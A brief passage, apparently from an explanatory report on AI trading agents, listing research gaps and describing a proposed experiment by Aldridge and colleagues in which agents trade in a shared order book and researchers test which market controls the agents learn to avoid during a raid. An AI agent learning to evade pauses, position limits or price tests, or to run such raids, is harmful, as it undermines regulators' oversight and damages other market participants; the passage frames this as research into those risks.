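| Testing agents in groups | Researchers have tested small groups of their own agents, but not different firms' trading systems |
| Rules for types of agent | A pilot without price impact or interaction |

Aldridge and colleagues say the natural next step is a shared order book in which all three types of agent trade together. If short selling were added, researchers could run the same raid under a pause, a position limit and a price test, and see which of these controls the agents learn to avoid.
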